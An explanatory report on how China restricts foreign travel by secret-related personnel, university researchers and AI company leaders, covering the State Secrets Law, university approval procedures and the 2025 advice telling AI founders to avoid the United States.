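Scientists can enter the category while still graduate students. The 2016 national rules on secret-related graduate students cover those who take part directly in classified research or handle a good deal of classified material. These students normally see only confidential-level information, and a supervisor who wants to show them information classified at a higher level must ask the institution.

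### Approval for a trip abroad

Article 45 of the law requires secret-related personnel to get approval from the "relevant departments" before leaving the country, whether for a holiday or a conference. The authorities must refuse if they believe that the departure would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. This test closely resembles the one for refusing a passport under Article 13 of the Passport Law. The authorities do not have to show that the traveller plans to leak anything or has broken a rule.

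Article 52 of the regulations sets out the procedure. The employer's personnel department and secrecy office each give an opinion, and then whoever has authority over the person's appointment or foreign trips decides. For the head of a laboratory, that is presumably a body above the laboratory. The traveller must have secrecy training before departure and promptly report relevant events abroad.

Secrecy reminder rules for foreign scientific exchange, which Southwest Jiaotong University has posted online, add paperwork to scientific trips. The office that processes the trip gives the scientist a code of conduct to read, a pledge to sign and a registration form to fill in. A scientist who goes abroad several times in one year needs only one reminder. The drafters evidently expected some secret-related scientists to travel often, so the approval rule was not meant as a general ban.

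How easily a person gets approval probably depends on their grade. The surveying academy's policy of generally refusing private trips covers only its core secret-related staff. Neither the law nor the regulations require automatic refusal for any grade, set a deadline for a decision, or provide for an appeal against a refusal. Employers have a reason to be cautious, because under Article 67 of the regulations the managers responsible can be disciplined or prosecuted if they break the rules on managing secret-related staff and a leak then occurs. They face no comparable risk for refusing a harmless trip.

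Article 45 requires approval for foreign travel, but press accounts sometimes describe a lighter duty. Deccan Herald's *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*, for example, refers to a duty to "report" the travel in advance.

The penalty for leaving without approval is less clear. Article 57 of the law lists twelve specific breaches, such as illegally copying secrets or sending them abroad. Travelling without permission is not among them, though a final catch-all clause on other violations could cover it. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, confirm that for public officials a missing approval is generally an internal matter and not an exit ban. The same probably applies to a scientist who has taken no secrets along, although Article 45 makes the scientist's duty to get approval a matter of national law, not just workplace rules.

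### Restrictions after leaving the post

A secret-related person who resigns or moves to other work enters the post-employment secrecy period. During this period, Article 46 of the law forbids them to take a job or leave the country "in violation of regulations". Xie's description of the earlier law mentions a limit on jobs but not on travel, so legislators appear to have added the travel restriction in 2024.

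The wording still allows trips that comply with the rules, so it is not a complete travel ban. Little may change for the traveller at first. Nanchang Hangkong University manages former secret-related staff according to their old grade until the period ends, which would mean the same approval procedure as before.

Neither the law nor the regulations specify the length of the period. Under Article 53 of the regulations, the employer sets it when the person leaves. Henan province's secrecy rules of February 2026 also give no figure, and only require each organisation to manage its secret-related staff's trips and departures. Xie attributes the ranges in the table to the national secrecy administration, but he wrote before the 2024 revision, and the administration may have changed them since.

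Restrictions can continue after a person leaves the state sector. According to Xie, people who leave for other kinds of employment must tell their old employer where they are going. The employer then asks the city's secrecy office to take over, and that office works with the labour authorities and the police where the person lives. The duty to keep the secrets lasts much longer than the travel restrictions. Under Article 20 of the law, information can normally stay classified for up to 30 years if it is top secret, 20 if secret and 10 if confidential.

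A dispute at a rocket-engine institute in Xi'an shows how an employer can use the secrecy period against a scientist who wants to leave. In 2018 a private company hired away a researcher surnamed Zhang, raising his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to about a million. The institute announced that he was an important secret-related person with a two-year secrecy period, the maximum for that grade in Xie's figures. It asked a labour arbitration commission to order him to return to work and serve the period there.

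Xie believes the institute misunderstood the rule, since a person may serve the secrecy period after leaving the employer. He found the same mistake at several state-owned defence firms. More broadly, he objects that employers decide who counts as secret-related and for how long, even though they benefit from keeping skilled staff. Some also extend the secrecy period to protect commercial information. It is also unsettled whether scientists who want to challenge a period should bring a case against the employer or the secrecy administration.

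Xie also criticised the lack of compensation during the period. Article 43 of the current law and Article 55 of the regulations now provide for benefits or compensation for people whose rights the secrecy rules restrict, but set no amount.

### The evidence on nuclear scientists

It is much harder to document how these travel controls work at a nuclear institute. Bloomberg's May article, as republished by ThePrint, cites no rule, institute or individual case. The secrecy law fits nuclear scientists well, since weapons design is an obvious state secret, but it has no provision specific to nuclear work.

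The more detailed rules for weapons scientists are probably in other documents. Under Article 15 of the law, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets the scope of military secrets. The science ministry and the secrecy administration issued secrecy rules for science and technology in 2015, but these exclude defence science, which has its own regulations. Outsiders therefore know much less about the rules for the most sensitive laboratories than about the general law.

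Secret and open nuclear work can be hard to separate because of how China's early weapons programme developed. Nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs says in testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) that Chinese nuclear scientists were at first interested in peaceful uses of atomic energy. After the Party's Politburo decided in 1955 to build nuclear weapons, the state put many of these scientists to work on the bomb, which China first tested in 1964. The same organisations did both civilian and military work, and China did not begin building nuclear power plants until the 1980s.

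An assignment from the state would have turned those scientists' academic speciality into secret work. Hibbs's account does not cover what happened when they wanted to travel, and the present law does not show this either, because the first State Secrets Law came more than thirty years after the 1955 decision. The early programme is good evidence that China moved civilian experts into secret work on a large scale, but weak evidence for any particular travel rule.

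Chinese nuclear science kept some contact with the outside world despite secrecy. Hecker (2026), who spent many years in the American nuclear weapons complex, recounts a history of cooperation between China and the United States on nuclear science and security. He also disputes the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly by imitation and theft. Such cooperation requires some contact between specialists, but it does not show which Chinese scientists needed permission to go abroad or how often the authorities refused.

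Under the present law, a physicist who works on warhead design almost certainly holds a secret-related post, probably of the core grade, and would need approval for every trip while in that post. An engineer who studies the safety of civilian reactors and publishes the results may have no access to state secrets, and would then fall outside Article 45, though a state employer might still keep the engineer's passport under its general staff rules. This is how the law should work as written, but an individual institute may apply the secret-related label more widely.

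### Whether an AI engineer could hold state secrets

An engineer at a private AI company could fall into the same legal category. Someone would first have to classify information that the engineer uses. The company would then have to designate the engineer's post as secret-related, vet the engineer and assign a grade. Article 45 would apply only after these steps.

The grounds for classification are broad enough to include AI. Under Article 9 of the 2015 science and technology rules, officials should classify technology, even if it has no military use, if a leak could reduce the country's international competitiveness in science and technology. Article 19 mentions key technical know-how, parameters and processes. An unpublished method for training a much better model could plausibly qualify.

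Article 11 excludes technology from classification as a state secret if it is already public in China or abroad, or if its spread is hard to control. Once a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, officials cannot make those weights a state secret, though they could still classify the unreleased data or methods behind them. The rules also reserve the top secret level for technology whose leak would do especially serious damage. If officials followed this, and the company graded its staff as the Nanchang university does, most AI engineers would be in the important or general grade. Under Xie's ranges, they would then face restrictions for between six months and two years after they left.

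Outsiders will find it hardest to check whether AI methods are on the official lists of what counts as secret. The secrecy administration draws up these lists with the central ministries. Under the 2025 rules on classifying state secrets, officials publish them only within the relevant circles, and a list can itself be secret. Under Article 25 of the implementing regulations, an organisation can also provisionally classify a matter that meets the legal test but is not on the lists. It then has ten working days to refer the matter to the secrecy authorities, who have another ten to decide.

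A private company cannot make its inventions state secrets just by calling them secret. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels of secrecy, and city authorities at the lower two. A company without classification power must ask a body that has it. Under Article 15 of the 2015 rules, a company with no parent body or supervising ministry must ask the provincial science department.

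The state can also delegate the power. Under the 2025 rules, an organisation can receive it if it produces an average of at least six state secrets a year over three years. An organisation that does secret work for the delegating body can also receive it for specific matters. A delegation normally lasts no more than five years, and the organisation cannot pass the power on.

Government work is a simpler route. If a ministry hires an AI company for a classified project, any material the company produces from the ministry's secrets has the same classification as those secrets, so the company doesn't need the power to classify it. Under Article 47 of the regulations, a company that does secret work must have existed in China for at least a year, must have had no leaks in the past year and must normally use Chinese citizens for the work. Weapons research also requires a formal secrecy licence.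 Engineers at the company without access to the project's secrets would remain outside the category.

It is less clear who would approve the engineer's trips. Article 52 gives the decision to whoever controls appointments or foreign travel. A state laboratory has a superior body with those powers, but a private start-up usually does not. The ministry behind the project or the local secrecy office might decide, but the regulations do not settle this.

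### Trade secrets and state secrets

Most of what an AI company keeps confidential is a trade secret, which Xie defines as business information that has commercial value, is not publicly known and that its owner takes steps to protect. A company can create a trade secret without official approval, and disputes over it normally involve the company, its staff and its competitors.

| | State secret | Trade secret |
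|---|---|---|
| Reason for protection | A leak could harm national security or interests | The information has commercial value to its owner |
| Who decides | A body with classifying power | The company |
| Limits after leaving | A secrecy period with limits on jobs and travel | A non-compete agreement of up to two years, which limits jobs |
| Approval for foreign trips | Required | Not required |

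An employee under a non-compete agreement is also entitled to pay. Xie notes that if the agreement sets no amount, courts will award 30 per cent of the person's average monthly wage over the previous year.

Article 29 of the 2025 rules forbids officials to classify a trade secret as a state secret. Xie believed that private firms mostly hold trade secrets, but he also found that the two kinds of secret overlap at many firms. For example, the same training method might give a company a commercial advantage and, in the state's view, give China an advantage over the United States. To classify the method, an official would have to rely on the national interest, because its value to the company would not be enough.

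### The missing link to the 2026 curbs

The law could therefore reach some AI engineers, but there is little evidence that the authorities have used it for the 2026 curbs. Bloomberg's sources did not mention state secrets, secret-related posts or a secrecy period. Choosing people for their importance to the country also differs from the secrecy law's test, which depends on access to classified information. The two groups may overlap a good deal, since a company's most valuable researchers often know the most about its unreleased work, but an engineer with no access to state secrets is not secret-related under Article 43, however talented.

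Apart from a claim that some DeepSeek staff may hold state secrets, the closest evidence comes from the AI chip executive, who told Sing Tao that the chip company's secret-related personnel needed approval to travel. Sing Tao did not establish which information officials had classified, or whether any of it concerned AI models.

The secrecy law provides even less basis for the family rule that Bloomberg reported in September 2026. Articles 45 and 46 restrict only secret-related personnel, so a spouse or child with no such post needs no approval under either article. When the authorities ask relatives to seek permission, they must be relying on some other rule or on informal pressure.

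## Trip approval for university researchers

Most university researchers hold no state secrets, so the secrecy law does not restrict their travel. They still need permission to attend a conference abroad, because Chinese public universities treat attendance as official business. Many universities post their procedures online, often with the forms, but it is harder to find out how often they refuse permission.

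### Official and private trips

An official trip is one in which a state body sends someone abroad to do its work, for a fixed time and by a fixed route. The University of Science and Technology of China uses the term for trips of less than 180 days. In 2014 the University of Jinan counted conferences, academic visits, further study and teaching abroad as official travel if they were publicly funded.

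Researchers cannot easily use a private trip (a holiday or family visit) to avoid the official procedure. Under a 2024 notice, Guangzhou University in principle refuses private applications from staff who want to attend a conference as members of the university. Staff who want a holiday must apply at least five days ahead and normally travel outside term time.

People travelling on official business use a separate passport, which their employers keep between trips. According to *中国因公出国管理体制及因公护照介绍(2014)* (2017), a 2014 account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, one authority approves the purpose of the trip and another checks the traveller's criminal record, work performance and character. The passport office then issues the passport.

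Border officers can enforce the approval system when staff travel on this passport. According to a November 2025 guide from the computer school at the Beijing Institute of Technology, staff who use one to visit a visa-free country must show an exit certificate at the border. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology takes at least three working days to issue it. Researchers who travelled on their ordinary passports would not need the certificate, but they would probably have to pay for the trip themselves. Nankai University, in Tianjin, does not reimburse anyone who travels on an ordinary passport without permission.

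Nankai's international office keeps most official passports. Staff must return them within seven days of coming home, or within five working days if they cancel the trip. The office can stop accepting applications from staff who don't return them, and the personnel office will not process a resignation or retirement until the passport is returned. Travellers may not carry their official and ordinary passports on the same trip.

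Nankai handles custody of ordinary passports separately, through its organisation and personnel offices. Some universities have been less strict than Wuhan was with its computer scientists. Firstpost describes a 2019 notice at Taizhou University that required only that staff get the personnel department's approval for private trips.

### A conference trip from Nankai University

Nankai's March 2024 rules cover a trip in detail from start to finish. For example, a lecturer might want to present a paper in Vienna, leaving China on 1 September and returning on 8 September.

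The trip should already be in the department's plan for the year, which lists each traveller, destination, purpose and budget. If it is not, the department has to fit it within its existing total. The lecturer also needs an invitation on headed paper from the host in Austria, stating the dates, the purpose and who will pay. Nankai does not accept invitations that come through an agency, a foreign mission in China or an overseas Chinese organisation.

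The department then posts the lecturer's name, schedule, flights, invitation and budget where colleagues can see them for at least five working days. It also briefs the lecturer, who signs several documents. The lecturer must apply online by 18 July, 45 days before departure. Trips to Hong Kong and Macau require 30 days' notice, and trips to Taiwan require 60.

The department, its Party committee and the relevant university offices must approve the application before it reaches the university leader in charge of foreign affairs, who makes the final decision. A head of department needs the approval of the university's Party secretary instead. The president and the Party secretary sign each other's applications, which then go to the Ministry of Education.

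After approval, the international office issues a document authorising the trip, and the city's foreign affairs office arranges the passport and visa. In Vienna the lecturer must spend at least two-thirds of the trip on substantive work and may not bring a spouse or children. A weekend in Prague would break the rules unless the university had approved it, although border officers would not normally check the lecturer's passport on the way.

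After returning to Tianjin, the lecturer must hand in the passport by 15 September. By 8 October the department must interview the lecturer, and the lecturer must file a report, which the department posts for at least five working days. Nankai pays the expenses only after approving the report. Anyone who travels without approval or changes the route may not have their expenses paid, and may face discipline and have later applications suspended.

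### What other universities ask for

Other universities use much the same steps but ask for different information. Sun Yat-sen University, in its staff guide *教职工临时因公出访办理-USC申请指南* (2025), tells staff to start two months ahead. Conference speakers must attach the letter accepting their paper, and anyone without a paper must explain why they need to attend. Staff going on an academic exchange of more than seven days must also file a research plan. The University of Science and Technology of China's *“ARP国际合作系统”报送出国批件申请的填写说明* (2020) is stricter about conferences and in principle limits trips to people who will give a talk or present a poster. A researcher who only wants to hear about competitors' work may therefore struggle to get approval.

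Applicants following Tsinghua University's *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请（90天（不含）以下）*, a guide to trips of under 90 days, fill in a form covering their relatives' jobs, political affiliation and place of residence, and whether any relative has foreign nationality or the right to live abroad long term. The guide does not explain how the university uses the answers, but a family already settled abroad could make a reviewer doubt that the applicant will return.

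The Beijing Institute of Technology limits the total number of official trips each year. A researcher who wants to take an unplanned trip must find a colleague willing to give up a planned one, and both sign a statement about the transfer.

An undated guide from Nanjing Agricultural University gives the clearest account of how long approval takes. Its steps, including a political review of about seven working days, add up to between 31 and 37 working days before the wait for a visa begins. The university asks researchers to apply three months ahead for trips to the United States and Africa, and two and a half months ahead for other places. According to the guide, a US visa interview takes four to six weeks to arrange, which could explain the longer lead time for the United States without any extra caution about the country.

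These procedures cover a lot of travel. Fudan University in Shanghai counted nearly 10,000 official trips by staff and students between January and November 2019 (Fudan University, 2019). By then, most staff and students could apply online.

### The travel limits of the 2010s

Chinese academics lost much of their freedom to plan trips during President Xi Jinping's campaign against official waste and corruption. In December 2012 the Party leadership adopted an "eight-point regulation" requiring fewer conferences and tighter control of foreign visits. The 2013 spending rules for official trips required public institutions, as well as government departments, to limit group sizes, destinations and days abroad.

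In 2015, the Ministry of Education limited scholars' trips abroad to five days for one country, eight for two and ten for three, according to Zhang's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022). Groups could have no more than six members, and a trip could not normally include more than three countries.

The days of departure and return counted too, so a visitor to one country had about three full days there. An undated notice at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school applied these limits to its basic medicine staff, though they could ask for longer to attend a conference or work with foreign partners. It advised them to avoid flights around midnight, because an exit stamp dated the day before the flight could put them over the limit. Anyone who overstayed had to explain in writing, and the university would take this into account when they next applied.

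Zhang argues that the government was trying to stop misuse of public money, not to discourage academic contact. The 2015 notice supports this reading, since it also banned travellers from taking their spouses and from using invitations arranged by agencies. But a rule written for officials on pleasure trips did not suit a scientist who needed two weeks in a foreign laboratory.

### The easing for research staff

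In 2016 the central government told universities to manage academic trips separately from other official travel. The British Council's *China relaxes controls on academic and research staff travelling overseas* reports that universities could now define academic exchange for themselves and draw up their own travel plans. Academics with permanent residence abroad no longer had to use an official passport.

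Universities soon rewrote their trip approval rules, including East China Normal University in July 2016, Beijing Forestry University in December 2016 and the China University of Petroleum in January 2017. The China University of Petroleum defined academic travel broadly, to include research, teaching, professional training and work for international scholarly bodies.

| | Administrative trip | Academic trip |
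|---|---|---|
| Typical purpose | General visits to partner universities, institutes or companies | Research, teaching or a major conference |
| Days abroad | Normally up to 5 for one country, 8 for two, 10 for three | As the work requires |
| Group size | Normally up to 5, or 6 with the president or Party secretary | As the work requires |
| Number of trips | Strictly controlled, with fixed limits for most university leaders | As the work requires |

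Deans and other managers who are also scholars can use the academic category, but Nankai generally expects its top leaders to take such trips during the holidays and pay for them from their own research funds.

Until late 2019, only 26 of the 75 universities directly under China's Ministry of Education could approve staff travel abroad themselves, according to *Chinese Ministry of Education delegates more autonomy to 49 universities* (Prest, 2019). The British Council's 2016 conclusion that universities no longer needed government approval to send staff abroad was therefore premature. The ministry gave the power to the other 49 in late 2019, and East China University of Science and Technology revised its procedure in 2021 to reflect the change. Even so, a 2022 guide from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is also under the ministry, listed approval by the city's foreign affairs office as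 a further step.

Local approval is not necessarily easier to get. Zhang cites a warning in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' newspaper that some university administrators saw paperwork as a way to avoid risk. Refusing a trip may be easier for a ministry official who never meets the applicant, but a university administrator may have to answer for approving one. The pandemic stopped most travel within months of the 2019 reform, so Zhang could not tell whether the reform had helped.

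### The tightening from 2020 onwards

Universities extended trip approval to online events in 2020, when hardly anyone could travel. Zhang found nearly identical rules at universities in different parts of the country, which suggests that the government coordinated them, but found no published government order. Scholars had to apply 15 days before attending a foreign webinar and three months before organising one. An NPR report on Michigan Public (2022) quotes an academic who said that scholars could no longer discuss some topics once thought non-political with foreign colleagues.

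Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international relations at Peking University, complained to China's annual political meetings in 2021 that the controls had become unreasonable. He said staff at some institutions needed permission to meet any foreigner and could meet the same person only twice a year. They also had to bring a colleague and write up the conversation. Zhang warns that these examples probably come from Jia's own field, and that natural scientists face much less political interference.

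The tightening reported since 2023 mainly affects private trips and ordinary passports. Human Rights Watch noted that the practice of holding employees' passports had spread to lower-level university staff. This restricts academics' lives, but it does not show that universities had begun to refuse conference trips.

The New York Times article in Deccan Herald states that the authorities have banned public employees' business trips for "ordinary research, exchange and study". This probably refers to study tours by officials, because the 2013 spending rules already prohibited "general" visits and inspection trips without a substantive purpose, and Nankai's rules still do. Read literally, however, the ban would end much academic travel.

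University documents from 2025 support the narrower reading. In March, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology issued new rules to encourage research staff to take part more widely in international exchange. In November, the Beijing Institute of Technology was still telling staff how to apply for trip approval. Neither document rules out stricter practice, since a university can approve fewer trips without changing its rules.

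### Researchers in defence and other classified work

A researcher with access to state secrets needs the same trip approval as other academics, plus clearance under the secrecy rules. Nankai requires such staff to register and apply under those rules. Under Wuhan University's 2019 rules, the secrecy office and the Institute of Advanced Technology register these researchers' official trips. Chinese universities often use the name "Institute of Advanced Technology" for the unit that manages defence research. Tsinghua staff with access to secrets sign a secrecy pledge before they leave and complete a record of the visit when they return.

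These extra steps depend on a person's access to secrets, so working at a university with defence ties does not trigger them by itself. The Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics does much defence research, yet its 2019 rules encourage academic staff to travel for conferences and joint research, while strictly controlling trips by officials. An aerodynamicist there with no classified work would, on paper, follow roughly the same procedure as a historian at Nankai.

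### Whether universities treat AI researchers differently

None of the university rules described here has a separate procedure for AI researchers. Even the computer school at the Beijing Institute of Technology uses the university's general system for its staff.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, which summarizes Bloomberg's May 2026 report, mentions existing limits on senior researchers at public educational institutions. It does not say that AI specialists among them faced stricter limits than other senior academics. The order for Wuhan's computer scientists to hand in their passports is more specific, but schools and hospitals were also collecting passports from staff with no technical expertise around the same time.

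Some evidence suggests that political pressure on AI academics has grown. The Hoover Institution (2026) lists a March 2026 South China Morning Post article about China's call to boycott a leading American AI conference over a sanctions-related ban. The call might make a cautious administrator hesitate to sign an application for that conference, although it does not change the approval procedure.

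Universities could also treat AI trips differently without writing new rules. Nankai's rules require it to refer a trip to a higher authority if the trip involves important sensitive issues or a "sensitive" country, but they don't define either term. If officials came to regard advanced AI research or the United States as sensitive, the university could no longer decide the lecturer's application itself.

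## The March 2025 advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States

In early 2025, officials advised the heads of China's private AI companies to avoid the United States, a much less formal measure than universities' written rules on travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported the advice on 28 February 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, and news organisations around the world carried the story the next day. According to Reuters' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately responded to requests for comment. The other accounts all derive from the Journal's report, so they help establish what it contained but do not independently confirm it.

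### Who received the advice

The advice was broader than headlines about AI leaders and the United States suggested. Officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. They also discouraged executives in AI and other strategically sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. None of the accounts mentions ordinary engineers.

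Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that the advice came from officials in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. The list does not include Guangdong, the southern province where Huawei and many other technology companies are based. Officials there may have given no such advice, or the Journal's sources may not have known about it.

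The accounts do not name the agency behind the advice. Officials in three places gave similar guidance, which suggests it came from the central government. The Journal also linked one founder's cancelled trip to instructions from Beijing, which probably means the national leadership rather than the city. But local officials could have acted on their own, knowing the leadership was worried about AI, much as Dongshu Liu believes mid-level officials did with passport controls.

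News organisations disagreed on how forceful the advice was. Reuters wrote that the authorities were "instructing" people. Newsmax (2025), an American news outlet, used "mandating" but added that there was no outright ban. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* used "advising", as did Park's (2026) retrospective for the technology site TechCrunch, *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself*.

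The details fit "advising" best, because executives could still travel if they had a strong enough reason, and the accounts mention no penalty for travelling without one.

### What officials feared

Reuters reports that officials feared experts would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government would detain executives and use them as a bargaining chip. The Decoder adds that officials worried American companies would obtain advanced technology through acquisitions or licensing agreements, and that highly skilled people would move abroad.

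The Decoder describes the feared disclosures as inadvertent, so officials did not necessarily doubt anyone's loyalty. A founder may reveal more than intended when answering questions from investors or at a conference. DeepSeek already published much of its research, but it still had plans to protect. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the company had intended to release R2, the successor to its R1 model, in early May 2025, but was trying to finish it sooner.

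DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would have known the technical details. In February he and 14 colleagues published a paper on a more efficient way for models to process text. At least 12 of the 15 authors had also worked on the R1 paper, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025).

Officials feared that Chinese companies would willingly agree to acquisitions and licences. The two sides could negotiate such a deal by video, but a founder looking for a buyer or an investor in California would probably want to go there. Meta's later purchase of Manus was an example of the kind of loss officials had feared. The concern applied less to DeepSeek's released models, because anyone could download R1 without buying the company. An American buyer would have gained more from DeepSeek's staff and unreleased work.

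Small companies are also vulnerable if a few people leave. DeepSeek had only 143 employees when it released R1, according to the French think tank Ifri (2025). Newsmax quotes Xiaomeng Lu, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought a brain drain could devastate a country's technology sector and summed up the advice as "Stay here, don't run away." Lu was interpreting the policy from outside, and Newsmax wrote only that China was "likely" worried about departures. Advice is also a weak way to prevent emigration, because someone who has decided to leave for good can ignore it.

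### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

The fear of detention came from the case of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Canada arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud connected with its sanctions on Iran. She had to seek bail in a Vancouver court. The Journal compared the risk to AI executives with her arrest.

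Meng's case helps explain why officials also discouraged visits to American allies. She was arrested in Canada, so avoiding the United States had not been enough to protect her. The comparison is imperfect because Meng faced a specific criminal accusation, and none of the accounts suggests that the United States had accused Liang or any other AI founder of a crime. But this difference would not have reassured Chinese officials much if they believed the charges against Meng were a pretext.

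China had responded to her arrest with similar advice to state-owned firms. Bloomberg's *China Asks State Firms to Avoid Travel to U.S. and Its Allies*, from January 2019, reports that the regulator that oversees about 100 central government companies had asked some of them to avoid business trips to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Staff who had to go could take only secure laptops their company had issued for use abroad. Like the 2025 report, this one relied on anonymous sources.

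The state firms had received their request from a body that supervises them for the government. Private AI companies have no equivalent supervisor, which may be why they heard from local officials instead. The 2025 advice was also more obviously about knowledge, because an executive at a state oil company might be a useful hostage, but an AI founder could also be a source of technical secrets.

China also used public travel advice in the dispute over Meng. *China Issues a Travel Advisory for Canada As Relations Continue to Decline* (Reints, 2019) describes a warning that the government issued in January 2019. But officials gave the 2025 advice privately to selected people, which makes its wording much harder for outsiders to check.

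It is unclear how much Meng's arrest changed executives' plans. In December 2018, Bloomberg's *U.S., China Executives Grow Wary on Travel After Huawei Arrest* reported growing concern but could not establish how many people were cancelling trips.

### How later summaries changed the reasons

By May 2026, some accounts gave reasons for the advice that only partly matched those reported in March 2025. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, which summarises Bloomberg's story about the approval rule, attributes the 2025 advice to concerns about data leaks, technology theft and talent poaching.

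| Fear in the March 2025 accounts | Version in The Decoder's May 2026 summary |
|---|---|
| Experts reveal confidential information | Data leaks |
| American companies obtain technology through acquisitions or licences | Technology theft |
| Skilled people move abroad | Talent poaching |
| A foreign government detains executives as leverage | Not mentioned |

"Leaks" fairly describes the first fear, although the concern covered what people might say as well as data. "Theft" is misleading because a company that sells or licenses its technology has agreed to part with it. "Poaching" is closer, but it implies that a foreign employer recruits the person, and the original concern also covered people who moved for their own reasons.

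The most important omission is the fear of detention, which was the only reason for the advice that concerned the travellers' own safety. Reuters and Asia Business Daily both reported it prominently. Without it, the advice looks like only an attempt to keep knowledge and people in China.

### Reports before and after a trip

Executives who decided to go despite the advice had to tell the authorities their plans before leaving, but they did not need approval. When they returned, they had to brief the authorities on what they had done and whom they had met.

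The accounts leave out most of the practical details, including which office received the reports, how far in advance travellers had to submit them, and what happened to anyone who did not. It is also unclear whether the debriefing was a written form or a conversation. The duty resembles Xiamen University's debriefings after private trips.

A report after the trip would help officials find out whether an executive had disclosed anything or received an offer from an American company, and they could also learn something about foreign competitors from it. The report beforehand gave officials time to object. An official who could not refuse a trip could still ask whether it was necessary, and a cautious executive might take the question as a refusal.

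Some version of this duty seems to have lasted until the approval rule, since Bloomberg's May 2026 story mentioned AI engineers at private companies who already had to report their trips. If those engineers were not the executives in the Journal's report, the duty may have spread to more junior staff, or there may have been two duties from the start.

### Liang Wenfeng and the Paris summit

The best-known example in the Journal's report is Liang's decision not to attend the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On 4 February, Fortune (2025) reported that the French president's office was in "talks" about hosting him. Shortly before the event, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah listed him as an invited guest but could not say whether he would come.

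According to the Journal, he declined. The Chinese outlet TMTPost published a short article titled *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025), but the text described him only as an invited guest and did not mention anything he did at the summit. The headline was probably a mistake.

Liang's reason for staying away is harder to establish. Asia Business Daily attributes his absence to the official advice, but Reuters reports only that he declined. He might well have turned down a crowded summit without official encouragement, since he had a reputation for avoiding publicity. Dawn noted that a former employer had called him "low-key and introverted" and that he had not spoken to any media since July 2024.

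Other Chinese participants did go to Paris. The government sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special representative (Dang, *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, South China Morning Post). Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, describes the launch of the China AI Safety & Development Association, which several Chinese research institutions set up together. China therefore did not object to all AI-related travel to an American ally. Officials may have been more worried about Liang than about safety researchers because he knew more about unreleased commercial models, but there is no direct evidence that they made this distinction.

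The cause is clearer in the Journal's other example, in which the founder of another major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after receiving instructions from Beijing. The accounts name neither the founder nor the company, so outsiders cannot check the story.

Chinese officials were still happy to meet foreign AI specialists in China. The Decoder noted that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said participants from around the world were welcome at an AI summit China planned for that summer. A meeting in China would let officials keep some contact with foreign experts without the risk that another country would detain a Chinese founder.

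### DeepSeek's R1 and the meeting with Xi

The advice became public less than six weeks after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model performed about as well as leading American systems at a much lower reported cost, and its release contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in global stock market value. DeepSeek's founder and researchers now looked far more important to China than they had a few months earlier.

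R1 cannot have started the policy, though, if the other founder cancelled a trip on official instructions in 2024. DeepSeek's success more likely led officials to warn more people, or to repeat an existing warning more firmly. It also made foreign journalists much more interested in Chinese AI companies, which could explain why the advice became known when it did.

On 17 February, Xi met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing. Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) interpreted the meeting as a sign of support for private business after years of turmoil. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counted 31 entrepreneurs, six of them from Zhejiang-based companies. Liang attended but gave none of the six speeches. Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), does not name him, but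 Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that listed him as a participant.

Xi told the entrepreneurs that they had excellent prospects and should combine business with patriotism. Nover (2025), writing for GZERO Media, connects the travel advice with Xi's call at this meeting for a "sense of national duty". The official accounts contain similar appeals but do not mention foreign travel. The meeting therefore shows what the leadership expected of founders in general, but it is not evidence that Xi personally told them to avoid the United States.

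On 28 February, the day the Journal published its story, Xi told the Politburo to strengthen national security, including in AI. That speech cannot have prompted the advice either, because the Journal's sources described guidance that officials had already given. But it suggests that local officials who worried about AI founders' trips shared the leadership's priorities.

### Why a founder might treat advice as an order

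None of the accounts describes a founder who ignored the advice and suffered for it. The idea that founders would feel bound by it is an inference, based mainly on officials' power over private companies.

The entrepreneurs at the February meeting had recently seen that power used. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view after November 2020, when the share offering of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was called off. RIETI describes the following years as a period of strict regulation for internet platforms and tutoring companies. Ma's presence at the meeting with Xi suggested that the government's attitude had softened, but it was also a reminder of how quickly a prominent founder could lose official favour.

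Xi's promises suggest what a company might fear. According to a fuller account from Xinhua, he promised to make financing easier for private firms, deal with unpaid bills, and act against arbitrary fines, inspections and seizures. He also warned that no company could escape punishment for breaking the law. Officials who can help with these problems can also delay their help because of a trip abroad, without giving the trip as the reason.

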